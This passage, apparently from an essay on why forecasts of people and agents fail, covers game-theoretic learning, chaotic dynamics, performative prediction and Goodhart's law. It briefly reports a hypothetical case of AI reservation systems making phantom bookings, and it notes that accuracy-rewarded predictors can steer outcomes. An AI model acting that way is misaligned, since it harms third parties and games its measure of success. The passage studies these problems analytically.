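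B's forecast almost never equals her break-even point exactly. She bases the forecast on her initial beliefs and what she has seen so far. After ten days there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories, so her way of learning can produce at most about a million different forecasts. Her tastes, and therefore her break-even point, could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range. The chance that her break-even point exactly matches one of those forecasts is zero, just as a perfectly sharp dart has no chance of hitting one of a million points marked on a board. The same is true on every later day, and for A as well.

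So each player will choose Heads or Tails for certain. Suppose B is certain to play Tails. If A's forecast is right, he will play Tails to match her. If B's forecast is also right, she should play Heads instead, which contradicts the assumption that she plays Tails. Starting from Heads leads to the same contradiction. At least one of them must therefore make a bad forecast every day. The error is more than a few percentage points, because that player gives a substantial probability to one choice when the other player is certain to make the opposite one.

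### Players who think ahead

Players who care about the future have more ways to learn. They might lose on purpose to see how their opponent reacts, or follow a long pattern that a patient opponent could work out. Foster and Young's theorem also applies to these players.

Let $q_t$ be the probability with which a player really chooses Heads on day $t$, and let $p_t$ be the opponent's forecast of it. The opponent learns to predict if the average squared error shrinks to nothing:

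$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - q_t)^2 = 0.$$

This is a fairly generous standard, since it allows bad forecasts for ever as long as they become rare enough.

The theorem starts with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both players choose at random among all their options. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins. Both players know the distribution these amounts were drawn from, but each sees only the amounts added to their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, can learn from past moves in any way, and can be extremely patient as long as they value future payoffs at least slightly less than present ones. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other's moves, and play never settles close to an equilibrium.

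The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose both players do learn to predict. Then at some point there is a long run of days on which both can expect to forecast well.
2. Either player can get about zero on average by choosing at random. Since one side's gains are nearly the other's losses, neither can expect much more than zero.
3. If a player were almost certain to choose Heads on one of these days, the other would see it coming, win that day and get more than step 2 allows. So both must be choosing at random on every day of the run.
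4. A player will do that only if a long run of Heads and a long run of Tails look exactly equally good. Raising the payoffs from Heads slightly would break the tie, so the tie requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs, which has probability zero.

The players have difficulty predicting each other because neither knows the other's tastes, and as each tries to infer them, their inferences change the behaviour they are studying. Neither chaos nor a lack of computing power causes this difficulty.

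### A grain of truth

An earlier result, published by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993, seems to support the opposite conclusion. As Foster and Young describe it, each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using and updates them during the game. If those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, then with probability one the players learn to predict each other's play.

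The two results are compatible, because the players in the penny game don't meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Starting in 1997, John Nachbar argued in published work that the condition is very hard to meet in games like this one. Foster and Young illustrate his point with players who each believe the other is tossing a biased coin and try to learn the bias.

In their ten-day example, A has played Heads six times out of ten. If B started out thinking that every bias was equally likely, she now puts the chance that he will play Heads at $(6+1)/(10+2) = 7/12$, or about 58 percent. That is above her break-even point of 6/11, so she is certain to play Tails. But she has played Heads five times out of ten, so A, who reasons in the same way, puts the chance that she will play Heads at 50 percent, as if she were tossing a fair coin. Each player's beliefs allow for a coin of any bias, but not for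 an opponent who chooses in response to past play.

A and B could consider a wider range of strategies, but their best responses would then become more complicated too, and might fall outside even the wider range. Nachbar argued that it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that contains the players' own best responses. More generally, Young (2008) writes in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling* that each player's learning complicates what everyone else has to learn.

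Kalai and Lehrer's result is more encouraging about predicting agents who follow rules that others would think of. Someone who arrives in a new country unsure which side of the road people drive on will learn within a minute, because "everyone drives on the left" is an obvious possibility and nobody gains by breaking the pattern. Most of what a council needs to predict about its residents is probably more like this than like matching pennies, but tax evasion, crime, bargaining and competition between firms all partly resemble that game.

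### What an onlooker can still predict

Foster and Young's theorem is about the players' forecasts of each other's next move, and they point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in the average behaviour. In matching pennies, for example, players can follow a simple learning rule called fictitious play. Each player assumes that the other will choose Heads as often as in the past, and plays the best response. Their forecasts of the next move keep failing, but the overall proportions of Heads and Tails still converge to the equilibrium proportions.

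An onlooker can get useful and surprising predictions from the equilibrium. Suppose a driver saves £5 by parking on a double yellow line but pays a £50 fine if a warden comes. Parking illegally is worth it if wardens visit on fewer than 10 percent of days. Suppose also that a patrol costs the council £10, and that catching an illegally parked car is worth £40 to the council because it keeps the street clear. A patrol is then worth it if the chance of finding an illegally parked car is more than 25 percent. In equilibrium, wardens visit on 10 percent of days and drivers park illegally 25 percent of the time, but nobody can predict whether a warden will come on a particular day.

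If the council doubles the fine to £100, drivers still park illegally 25 percent of the time in the new equilibrium, contrary to the obvious prediction that they would do so less. The wardens visit on only 5 percent of days, because each side's equilibrium probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the council kept sending wardens on 10 percent of days, the doubled fine would deter all these drivers. The effect of the fine therefore depends on whether the council changes its patrols in response to the drivers, which it may not have thought of as part of the policy.

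Averages can also conceal harm. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study a large population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people choose them, such as two roads. Different groups of drivers can start with different habits and adjust at different speeds. In the simplest case all drivers are alike. Let $x$ be the share who take the first road today, $b$ the share that would make the two roads equally fast, and $a$ how strongly drivers react. Tomorrow's odds of taking the first road are then

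$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{x}{1-x}\, e^{-a(x-b)}.$$

If the first road is too crowded today, fewer people take it tomorrow. The share of drivers on it settles at $b$ if they react gently, but overshoots if they react strongly. For example, if the roads are identical and $a$ is about 9.24, the share can alternate forever between 80 percent and 20 percent.

Bielawski and colleagues prove that if the two roads differ and drivers adjust fast enough, the share of drivers on each road varies chaotically from day to day. But each road's average share over time still converges to the equilibrium value, so an analyst with only annual figures would think the daily shares had become stable.

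They would be having a worse time than the figures suggest, though. Suppose a road takes 60 minutes when everybody uses it and proportionally less otherwise. With an even split, everyone's trip takes 30 minutes. If the split alternates between 80–20 and 20–80, the average is still even, but on any given day 80 percent of drivers spend 48 minutes on the road and the other 20 percent spend 12. The average trip takes

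$$0.8 \times 48 + 0.2 \times 12 = 40.8 \text{ minutes}.$$

Bielawski and colleagues prove that average travel time rises in this way whenever the drivers' route choices fail to settle. This can happen even though the drivers would all gain from spreading out, unlike the players in the penny game, who are opponents.

Foster and Young's theorem also has limited implications for real people because it assumes perfectly rational players, who always take the better option, even if it is better by a billionth of a penny. Someone who was a little more likely to choose Heads when it was a little better would behave randomly near the break-even point even without an exact tie, and an opponent could learn those probabilities. Perfect rationality usually makes agents easier to predict, as it does for Braess's drivers, but in the penny game it is part of what makes them hard to predict.

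### How often learning turns chaotic

Galla and Farmer studied players of this less perfect kind. Two players each have 50 possible moves, and the payoffs for every combination are random numbers that stay fixed throughout the game. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every move $i$, and updates it each round:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \text{(what move } i \text{ would have earned this round)}.$$

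The number $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. If it is 0.1, a result from ten rounds ago counts about 35 percent as much as a new one, and if it is 0.01, about 90 percent as much. The player then chooses move $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. Economists have found that learning rules of this kind describe reasonably well how people play simple laboratory games.

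In some games, both players' probabilities settled down. In others they cycled forever or became chaotic, and a move could be common for a while and then have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$. The outcome depended largely on how quickly the players forgot and how opposed their interests were. Probabilities generally settled down when one player's gain was the other's loss and the players forgot quickly, but generally didn't when the payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories.

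Galla and Farmer's directly opposed players often settled down, while those in Foster and Young's theorem never do. This is because Galla and Farmer's players choose moves with probabilities that change smoothly with the scores, so they can keep mixing their moves even when the scores aren't exactly tied.

How hard chaos is to predict depends partly on its dimension, which is roughly the number of separate quantities an observer would have to track. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports low-dimensional chaos even when each player has only two options. It also raises the question of whether the learning rules involved represent real players, and whether experiments could detect the chaos. An observer can try to predict low-dimensional chaos by finding similar moments in the past and seeing what followed. In Galla and Farmer's larger games, the dimension could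 be so high that no reasonable amount of data would contain a close enough match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, but they haven't proved it.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the model to any number of players. Simulation becomes impractical as players are added, because a game with ten players who each have ten moves has $10^{11}$ payoffs. So they simulated games with two to five players and used methods from statistical physics to calculate what happens when the number of possible moves is very large.

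When payoffs are unrelated, they found that $p$ players settle into a single stable pattern only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ has been rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. More players therefore have to forget faster, or respond less strongly to past success, if they are to settle down. When the number of players is large, nearly the same threshold applies to players with opposed interests. The unstable region keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of players.

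Players with shared interests and long memories do settle into a stable pattern of behaviour, but there can be several such patterns, and which one they reach depends on where they started. For example, shopkeepers may all do well if the whole street opens late and all do badly if only one or two shops try it. The council could then be confident that the street will settle into either opening late or not, but have no idea which.

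These results show how much of the model's range of settings is unstable, but not how many real situations are. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one family of learning rules, although they cite later work on six learning algorithms that reached similar conclusions. I would put more weight on the limitation that the model's payoffs are random. Real payoffs usually have some structure, like the roads in Braess's example, where any sensible way of learning would lead drivers to the narrow roads. In the model, every player's payoff also depends on what every other player does, whereas a shopkeeper mostly watches a few neighbours, so a town of 20,000 people isn't equivalent to a game with 20,000 players.

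Even a simulated forecast can mislead. Some of the games looked chaotic for a very long time and then suddenly settled, so an observer who watched only the early rounds would have wrongly concluded that they were chaotic.

### When the agents are AI systems

Forecasters now also have to predict how AI systems will react, and developers use these systems to make forecasts. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a system can't deal with other agents just by predicting them better. Developers mostly train and test AI on fixed data, as though the world won't react when they release it. In the paper's hypothetical example, three reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its own job well, but the evening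 ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants.

Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons why the systems can't predict these reactions. A powerful new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data can't show how people will respond. People may also change their behaviour in response to the predictions. And many people, institutions and algorithms acting together can behave in too many ways to model.

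The last of these reasons is weaker than it seems. Braess's drivers have far more joint choices than anybody could list, yet a forecaster can work out by hand what they'll do. No driver has seen the new link before, either, so novelty alone doesn't make reactions unpredictable if the forecaster understands the incentives. Trivedi and colleagues describe how people and institutions adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". That is close to Hayek's view, and it means a system could expect restaurants to start overbooking without knowing which ones will.

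They also offer a mathematical argument that optimising harder can backfire. Let $\theta$ measure how aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, and let $J$ be how well it does once released. If the other agents' behaviour is $\pi_j$, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

The total effect of an action is its direct gain plus the effects of everyone else's reactions. Suppose an AI system gets better at finding underpriced second-hand furniture, which would save its user £10 a week if sellers did nothing. If sellers notice and raise their prices enough to cost the user £12 a week, the improvement leaves the user £2 worse off. If their reaction costs only £4, the user still gains £6.

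Trivedi and colleagues' proof assumes that other agents' reactions harm the system's performance enough to outweigh the direct gain. The conclusion is hard to deny under those conditions, but the proof doesn't show how often they hold. Reactions can also help, as when people learn to give a translation program clearer sentences.

Their alternative is for AI systems to take part in the process by which people, institutions and other systems adjust to one another. Taking part can reveal local knowledge, an advantage Hayek would have recognised. For example, a council that holds a public meeting, or closes the High Street to traffic for a trial month, learns things that its residents know but its traffic model leaves out. But taking part doesn't guarantee a good result. In Bielawski and colleagues' model, drivers with closely aligned interests do nothing except adjust to one another, and they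 still end up with longer trips. The penny players take part every day too, but they never learn to predict each other.

Trivedi and colleagues have another argument that would apply even to a perfect predictor. In an open society, people expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and an accurate forecast of what they'll do doesn't give anybody the right to decide for them. I find this more persuasive than the arguments about prediction, but it is a claim about legitimate authority, and it sets no limit on what a forecaster could know. (If people resist a decision because they think it is illegitimate, a good enough forecaster would have predicted that as well.)

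### What past behaviour reveals

Forecasters usually start predicting how an AI system will act in a new setting by looking at how it has acted before. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much this can reveal. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, that this model is accurate about the setting in which the system was trained, and that the system always chooses the best action according to the model. The forecaster can see the system's choices and their results but can't look inside it.

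The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll call the red pill and the blue pill. In the training data, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, the red pill works for everyone and the blue pill works for half. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Which pill will it choose?

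The red pill looks like the safe guess. But the other 60 percent of patients have never had good blood pressure, so nothing in the data shows how either pill would work for them if they did. The red pill's overall success rate could be anything from 40 percent, if it fails for all of them, to 100 percent. The blue pill's could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. The advantage of the red pill over the blue one therefore lies somewhere between

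$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.2 = 0.8.$$

Two systems could have behaved identically throughout training, with equally accurate models of the training data, and choose different pills now.

The observer can do better if the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose that 90 percent of the patients in training had good blood pressure, and the pills worked for the same proportions of them as before. The red pill's success rate would then be at least 90 percent and the blue pill's at most 55 percent, so the observer could rule out the blue pill. The observer could rule it out whenever more than two-thirds of the patients in training had good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice, and show that watching the system in several settings can narrow the range further.

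If the system learns only that something has changed, and nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much past behaviour there is to study. Some information about the new setting, such as the new patients' blood pressure readings, can narrow the range of possible choices again.

Bellot and colleagues make some assumptions that help the observer. When they let the system's model be slightly inaccurate, the lower end of the range for the red pill's advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system has a different goal from the one the observer measures, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer again can't infer anything about the system's choice from its past behaviour.

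In another way the results are pessimistic, because they concern what an observer can *prove*. The range from −0.4 to 0.8 includes models in which a pill that works for everyone with naturally good blood pressure fails for everyone whose good blood pressure comes from a drug. A doctor might reasonably think that unlikely and choose the red pill without proof. An observer could also go beyond the system's past behaviour by testing it on a few of the new patients or studying how it works inside. Similarly, council planners have never seen drivers use a new link, but they predict that drivers will use it because they assume that drivers understand roads in much the same way as they do.

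The theorems also assume a single agent whose setting may change but doesn't react to it strategically. Putting several agents together changes the setting for each of them, which can make their past behaviour a poor guide. An observer who has only watched each agent work alone may have no way to tell what the group would do once its members could exchange messages.

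## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome?

Once the council publishes a forecast, drivers and shopkeepers can react to it as well as to the road and to one another. This is the last source of failure on Merton's list. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it false, as when drivers avoid a predicted traffic jam and the jam never forms. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning that publishing them makes them true, as when depositors hear that a bank is about to fail and bring it down by rushing to withdraw their money.

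According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. A simple example shows that he was too pessimistic, though partly right.

### A forecast of the morning queue

Suppose the council publishes a forecast every evening of how many cars will be queueing at the High Street lights at 8.30 the next morning. Let $p$ be the forecast and $y$ the actual queue. The longer the predicted queue, the more drivers take the new road instead, so that

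$$y = 90 - 0.5p.$$

If the council predicts 80 cars, only 50 turn up. More generally, if it predicts $p$ cars, the number that turn up is $y = 90 - 0.5p$. The forecast comes true if $y = p$, which means $p = 90 - 0.5p$, or $p = 60$.

The council can find this number without knowing the formula, by using each morning's queue as its forecast for the next day. But if drivers respond more strongly, so that

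$$y = 150 - 1.5p,$$

this method fails. A forecast of 60 would still come true, because 150 − 90 = 60, but any other starting point leads away from it:

| Day | Forecast if $y = 90 - 0.5p$ | Forecast if $y = 150 - 1.5p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 59 | 57 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 59.75 | 53.25 |
| 5 | 60.125 | 70.125 |

In the first case, each forecast is half as far from 60 as the one before. In the second, each is one and a half times as far, so by the tenth day the council predicts an empty street, and from then on its forecasts alternate between 0 and 150.

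The difference could come from how much the drivers vary. Suppose 90 drivers would use the High Street if they expected no queue, and each switches to the new road when the forecast exceeds their personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 180 cars, each extra car in the forecast makes half a driver switch on average, which gives the first formula. With 150 drivers and limits spread evenly between 0 and 100 cars, each extra car in the forecast makes one and a half drivers switch on average.

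The council can fix the second case by correcting its forecast less. If it moves the forecast only halfway towards the actual queue each time, the forecast goes from 62 to 59.5 and then to 60.125. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes a similar pattern in a model where people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. The system swings back and forth forever if those people correct their expectations by the whole of their last error, but the swings die out if they correct only part of it.

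### Why some forecast usually comes true

Two papers published in 1954 showed that feedback doesn't by itself rule out a correct public forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices. Herbert Simon's paper studied elections, in which voters may shift toward the candidate who leads the polls (a bandwagon effect) or the one who trails (an underdog effect).

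Their argument needs only two assumptions. The outcome must be bounded, so that the queue, for instance, is always between 0 and 150 cars. The response must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Write $R(p)$ for the queue that follows a forecast of $p$. Then:

1. If the council predicts 0, the queue can't be shorter than predicted, so $R(0) \geq 0$.
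2. If it predicts 150, the queue can't be longer than predicted, so $R(150) \leq 150$.
3. As the forecast rises from 0 to 150, the queue therefore goes from being at least as long as the forecast to being at most as long. Since it never jumps, the two must be equal somewhere.

The point where the forecast and the outcome are equal is called a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument that such a point exists to forecasts of many quantities at once, such as the prices of several goods.

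The council can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. To calculate it, as Palacio-Vera points out, a forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose half the drivers in the first example ignore the forecast and always use the High Street. The response becomes $y = 90 - 0.25p$, and the correct forecast is 72. If the council publishes 60 because it thinks every driver will believe the forecast, 75 cars turn up.

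A pollster may not know whether publishing a poll will draw voters toward the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, link the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, and note that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

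More than one forecast can also be capable of coming true. If each depositor does whatever she expects the others to do, a forecast of calm will come true if everyone believes it, and so will a forecast of a bank run. A forecaster whom everyone believes can therefore choose the outcome and be right. Palacio-Vera concludes that the main obstacle to a correct public forecast in this situation is a lack of credibility, since a forecast that people only half believe won't bring about what it predicts.

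### All-or-nothing responses

The 1954 argument fails if the drivers' response to the forecast jumps. Suppose all 150 drivers switch to the new road if the forecast for the High Street is 60 cars or more. A forecast of 60 or more then empties the High Street, and a lower one puts all 150 cars on it. No forecast comes true, for the same reason that no displayed prediction about the contrary lamp was right.

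If the drivers' limits differ slightly, a correct forecast is possible again, but it isn't very useful. Suppose the limits are spread evenly between 59 and 61. The queue then shrinks from 150 to 0 as the forecast rises from 59 to 61, and the forecast is correct at about 60.2. But each extra car in the forecast deters 75 drivers, so if the council rounds its forecast to 60, the queue will be 75.

Critics of Simon's proof have objected that votes come in whole numbers, so no real response is perfectly continuous. This hardly matters if small changes in the forecast have little effect on what people do, because some whole-number forecast will be close to the truth. A traffic forecast, for example, could be within about one car. The objection is more serious if a small change in the forecast greatly changes what people do.

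### Models that change their own data

Many forecasts now come from models that make a separate prediction for each person. A bank's model may predict that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of performative predictions, which are predictions that, like the bank's, change the outcome they are about.

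Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases $z$ that arises once people use that model. The loss $\ell(z; \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a case. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things a modeller might want. A *stable* model has the lowest average loss on the data that it gives rise to itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(z; \theta).$$

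An *optimal* model has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would give rise to:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)} \, \ell(z; \theta).$$

After releasing a stable model, the modeller finds no reason in the new data to change it, but a different model might have led to data that were easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but exam results are a clearer example. Suppose half the pupils in a school have strong records and half have weak ones. A model gives strong pupils a $0.5 + \theta$ chance of passing and weak pupils a $0.5 - \theta$ chance. The forecasts encourage or discourage the pupils, so the real chance is $0.6 + 0.3\theta$ for strong pupils and $0.4 - 0.3\theta$ for weak ones. The model is stable when $\theta = 1/7$, because it then gives strong pupils a 64 percent chance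 and 64 percent of them pass.

If the loss is the squared error, however, the optimal model has $\theta = 0.25$. It gives strong pupils a 75 percent chance of passing, when 67.5 percent will pass, and weak pupils a 25 percent chance, when 32.5 percent will. These forecasts are wrong on average, but their squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.225 instead of 0.230) because they push the pupils towards more predictable results. As a result, more of the weak pupils fail than under the stable model.

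Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error *steering*, as opposed to learning. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes what happens when reports do affect the outcome. A predictor rewarded for accuracy may then do better with a forecast that won't come true.

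### When retraining settles down

Modellers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest data and releasing the new version. This is what the council did when it used each morning's queue as its next forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The three quantities describe successive steps in the feedback:

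- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If $\theta$ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far cases must move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- $\beta$ limits how strongly a shift in the data affects training. If a case moves by one unit, the slope of the loss, which tells the modeller which way to adjust $\theta$, changes by at most $\beta$.
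- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as $\theta$ varies. A sharply curved loss holds the best $\theta$ in place, so a given change in slope moves it less.

Changing the model by one unit therefore shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$. That shift changes the slope by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves the next model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than one, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

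With squared error $(y - p)^2$ as the loss for the council's forecasts, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. The forecasts therefore converge under the first response, where $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but not under the second, where $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss has no curvature, and the model jumps between two extremes forever, no matter how weak the feedback is.

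Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak enough, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case, with $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss after release. Someone who looked only at the latest data would see no sign of the problem.

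Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with a certain kind of tumour rarely live long, and doctors therefore stop offering them a treatment that would have helped. More of them die, and the model still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives the mathematical conditions under which a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. It also shows that a model whose probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If 30 percent of a group died before anyone saw the forecasts, and 30 percent still die afterwards, acting on the forecasts hasn't changed the group's death rate.

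### Measuring the feedback

According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict, are common and occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. This influence can be hard to detect, though, because a successful warning can look like a mistake. Suppose a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted, and prevents it by giving her extra care. To tell whether the prediction was wrong or the care worked, the hospital needs a record of the care it gave.

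Records of how people responded to a prediction are often missing. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9 that estimated the pupil's risk of dropping out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department never told schools how to act on the scores and never systematically collected data on what they did. If a pupil rated as high-risk graduated, the score may have been wrong, or it may have led a teacher to step in.

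Experiments can measure the feedback more directly. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, designed one to measure how far a search engine can steer people's clicks by rearranging its results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform, where a campaign changed the ranking of at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user is shown each day. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 percent and use at night by nearly 15 percent, and some of the increase in engagement lasted for weeks. The paper attributes these surprisingly large effects partly to the recommender system, which adapted to the change. A prediction based only on the change in ranking would probably have been much too low.

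People can also adapt to a forecast and make it look better than it is. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because participants changed their behaviour. The task was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is outside the laboratory.

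The best recent evidence on traffic comes from simulations. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) used real recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services, and varied the share of drivers who followed them. In every city simulated, as more drivers followed the recommendations, the recommended routes became more concentrated on a small set of roads. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light, so this kind of feedback isn't necessarily harmful overall.

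### Rules and targets

People respond to rules and targets much as they respond to forecasts. Suppose a council makes parking free on a few Saturdays a year, and shops sell 10 percent more on those days. That increase would not be a reliable guide to the effect of free parking every Saturday, because some shoppers may have been putting off purchases until the next free day, and they would no longer have a reason to wait.

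The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976, in what is now known as the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy and what they expected of it, so a new policy can change those patterns by changing people's behaviour. Lucas proposed modelling things that a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what they can afford, and using them to work out how people would behave under the new policy. The forecaster who predicted that drivers would crowd onto Braess's new link did the same thing on a small scale.

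Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made the related observation in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the council pays a contractor to reduce the number of cars that a sensor counts on the High Street, the contractor could divert cars down a side street that has no sensor.

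Perdomo and colleagues' theory covers many cases like this. In one of their examples, a bank scores loan applicants partly on things they can change, such as how many credit lines they have open. Applicants adjust these to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If the adjustments are small enough, a bank that keeps retraining its model will settle close to the best available scoring rule. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating the whole subject with Goodhart's law. Drivers who avoid a predicted jam aren't gaming a target, and a self-fulfilling forecast can make a measure look more accurate.

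People's reactions can also undo the benefits of a safety rule. Engineering studies had suggested that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the safety devices, such as seat belts, that the law required in American cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks when they feel safer, and concluded that this and other offsetting effects had cancelled almost all of the benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

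Serious crashes would have had to rise by about 20 percent for riskier driving alone to cancel the benefit, and later studies haven't supported an offset that large. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham found some signs of riskier driving but estimated that the devices' direct benefits were much larger. In a 2003 paper, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use across American states and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the federal safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully.

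It makes sense that the offset would be incomplete, because drivers can't react to a device they don't notice, such as a steering column that collapses in a crash, and crashing is painful and expensive even with a seat belt on. Peltzman was right that a forecast should include drivers' reactions, but the fact that drivers react doesn't show that they react enough to reverse the effect.

### Learning how people respond

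If people respond gradually and consistently, a forecaster can learn the response and allow for it. In the council's second example, a forecast of 62 led to a queue of 57, and a forecast of 57 led to one of 64.5. Lowering the forecast by 5 therefore added 7.5 cars. If the response is a straight line, the council can calculate from those two mornings that a forecast of 60 will come true. It would never have reached 60 by using each day's queue as the next forecast. Real data are noisier, so the council would need many more mornings. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for drawing valid statistical conclusions when a model changes the data it learns from.

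This only works if drivers keep responding to forecasts in the same way while the council is learning how they respond. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that releasing the same model always leads to the same data. But drivers who have seen several bad forecasts may stop believing them, which changes the forecast that would come true. Forecasting is even harder when people want the forecaster to be wrong. Burglars who read a police forecast may avoid the streets it lists, then go back once they realise that the police expect this. The police have no fixed response to discover, just as the penny players have none when they try to learn about each other.

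Keeping the forecasts secret would defeat the purpose of a warning, and anything the council did in response could still change the outcome. The council can often avoid the problem by making its forecast conditional. Suppose it announces that an embankment has a 20 percent chance of slipping this winter if nobody clears the drain, and a 1 percent chance if somebody does. The announcement may well lead somebody to clear the drain, but that doesn't make either number wrong. The difference between them is the effect of clearing the drain, which is what the council needs to know. But once somebody has cleared it, nobody will find out whether the 20 percent was right.

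## Can a predictor think of every possible harm?

The council could estimate the probability that the embankment would slip because an engineer had thought about the drain. If nobody had, the council would have had no forecast of a slip at all. Decision theorists use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

A forecaster who puts the chance of an embankment slipping at one in a million may be badly wrong, but she can check her estimate by looking up how often similar embankments have slipped or by paying for a survey. If nobody has thought of a harm, nobody will order a survey to look for it, and the expected-value calculation will leave it out. Whoever lists the possible harms can't tell from the list itself whether any are missing.

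### A refrigerant that passed its tests

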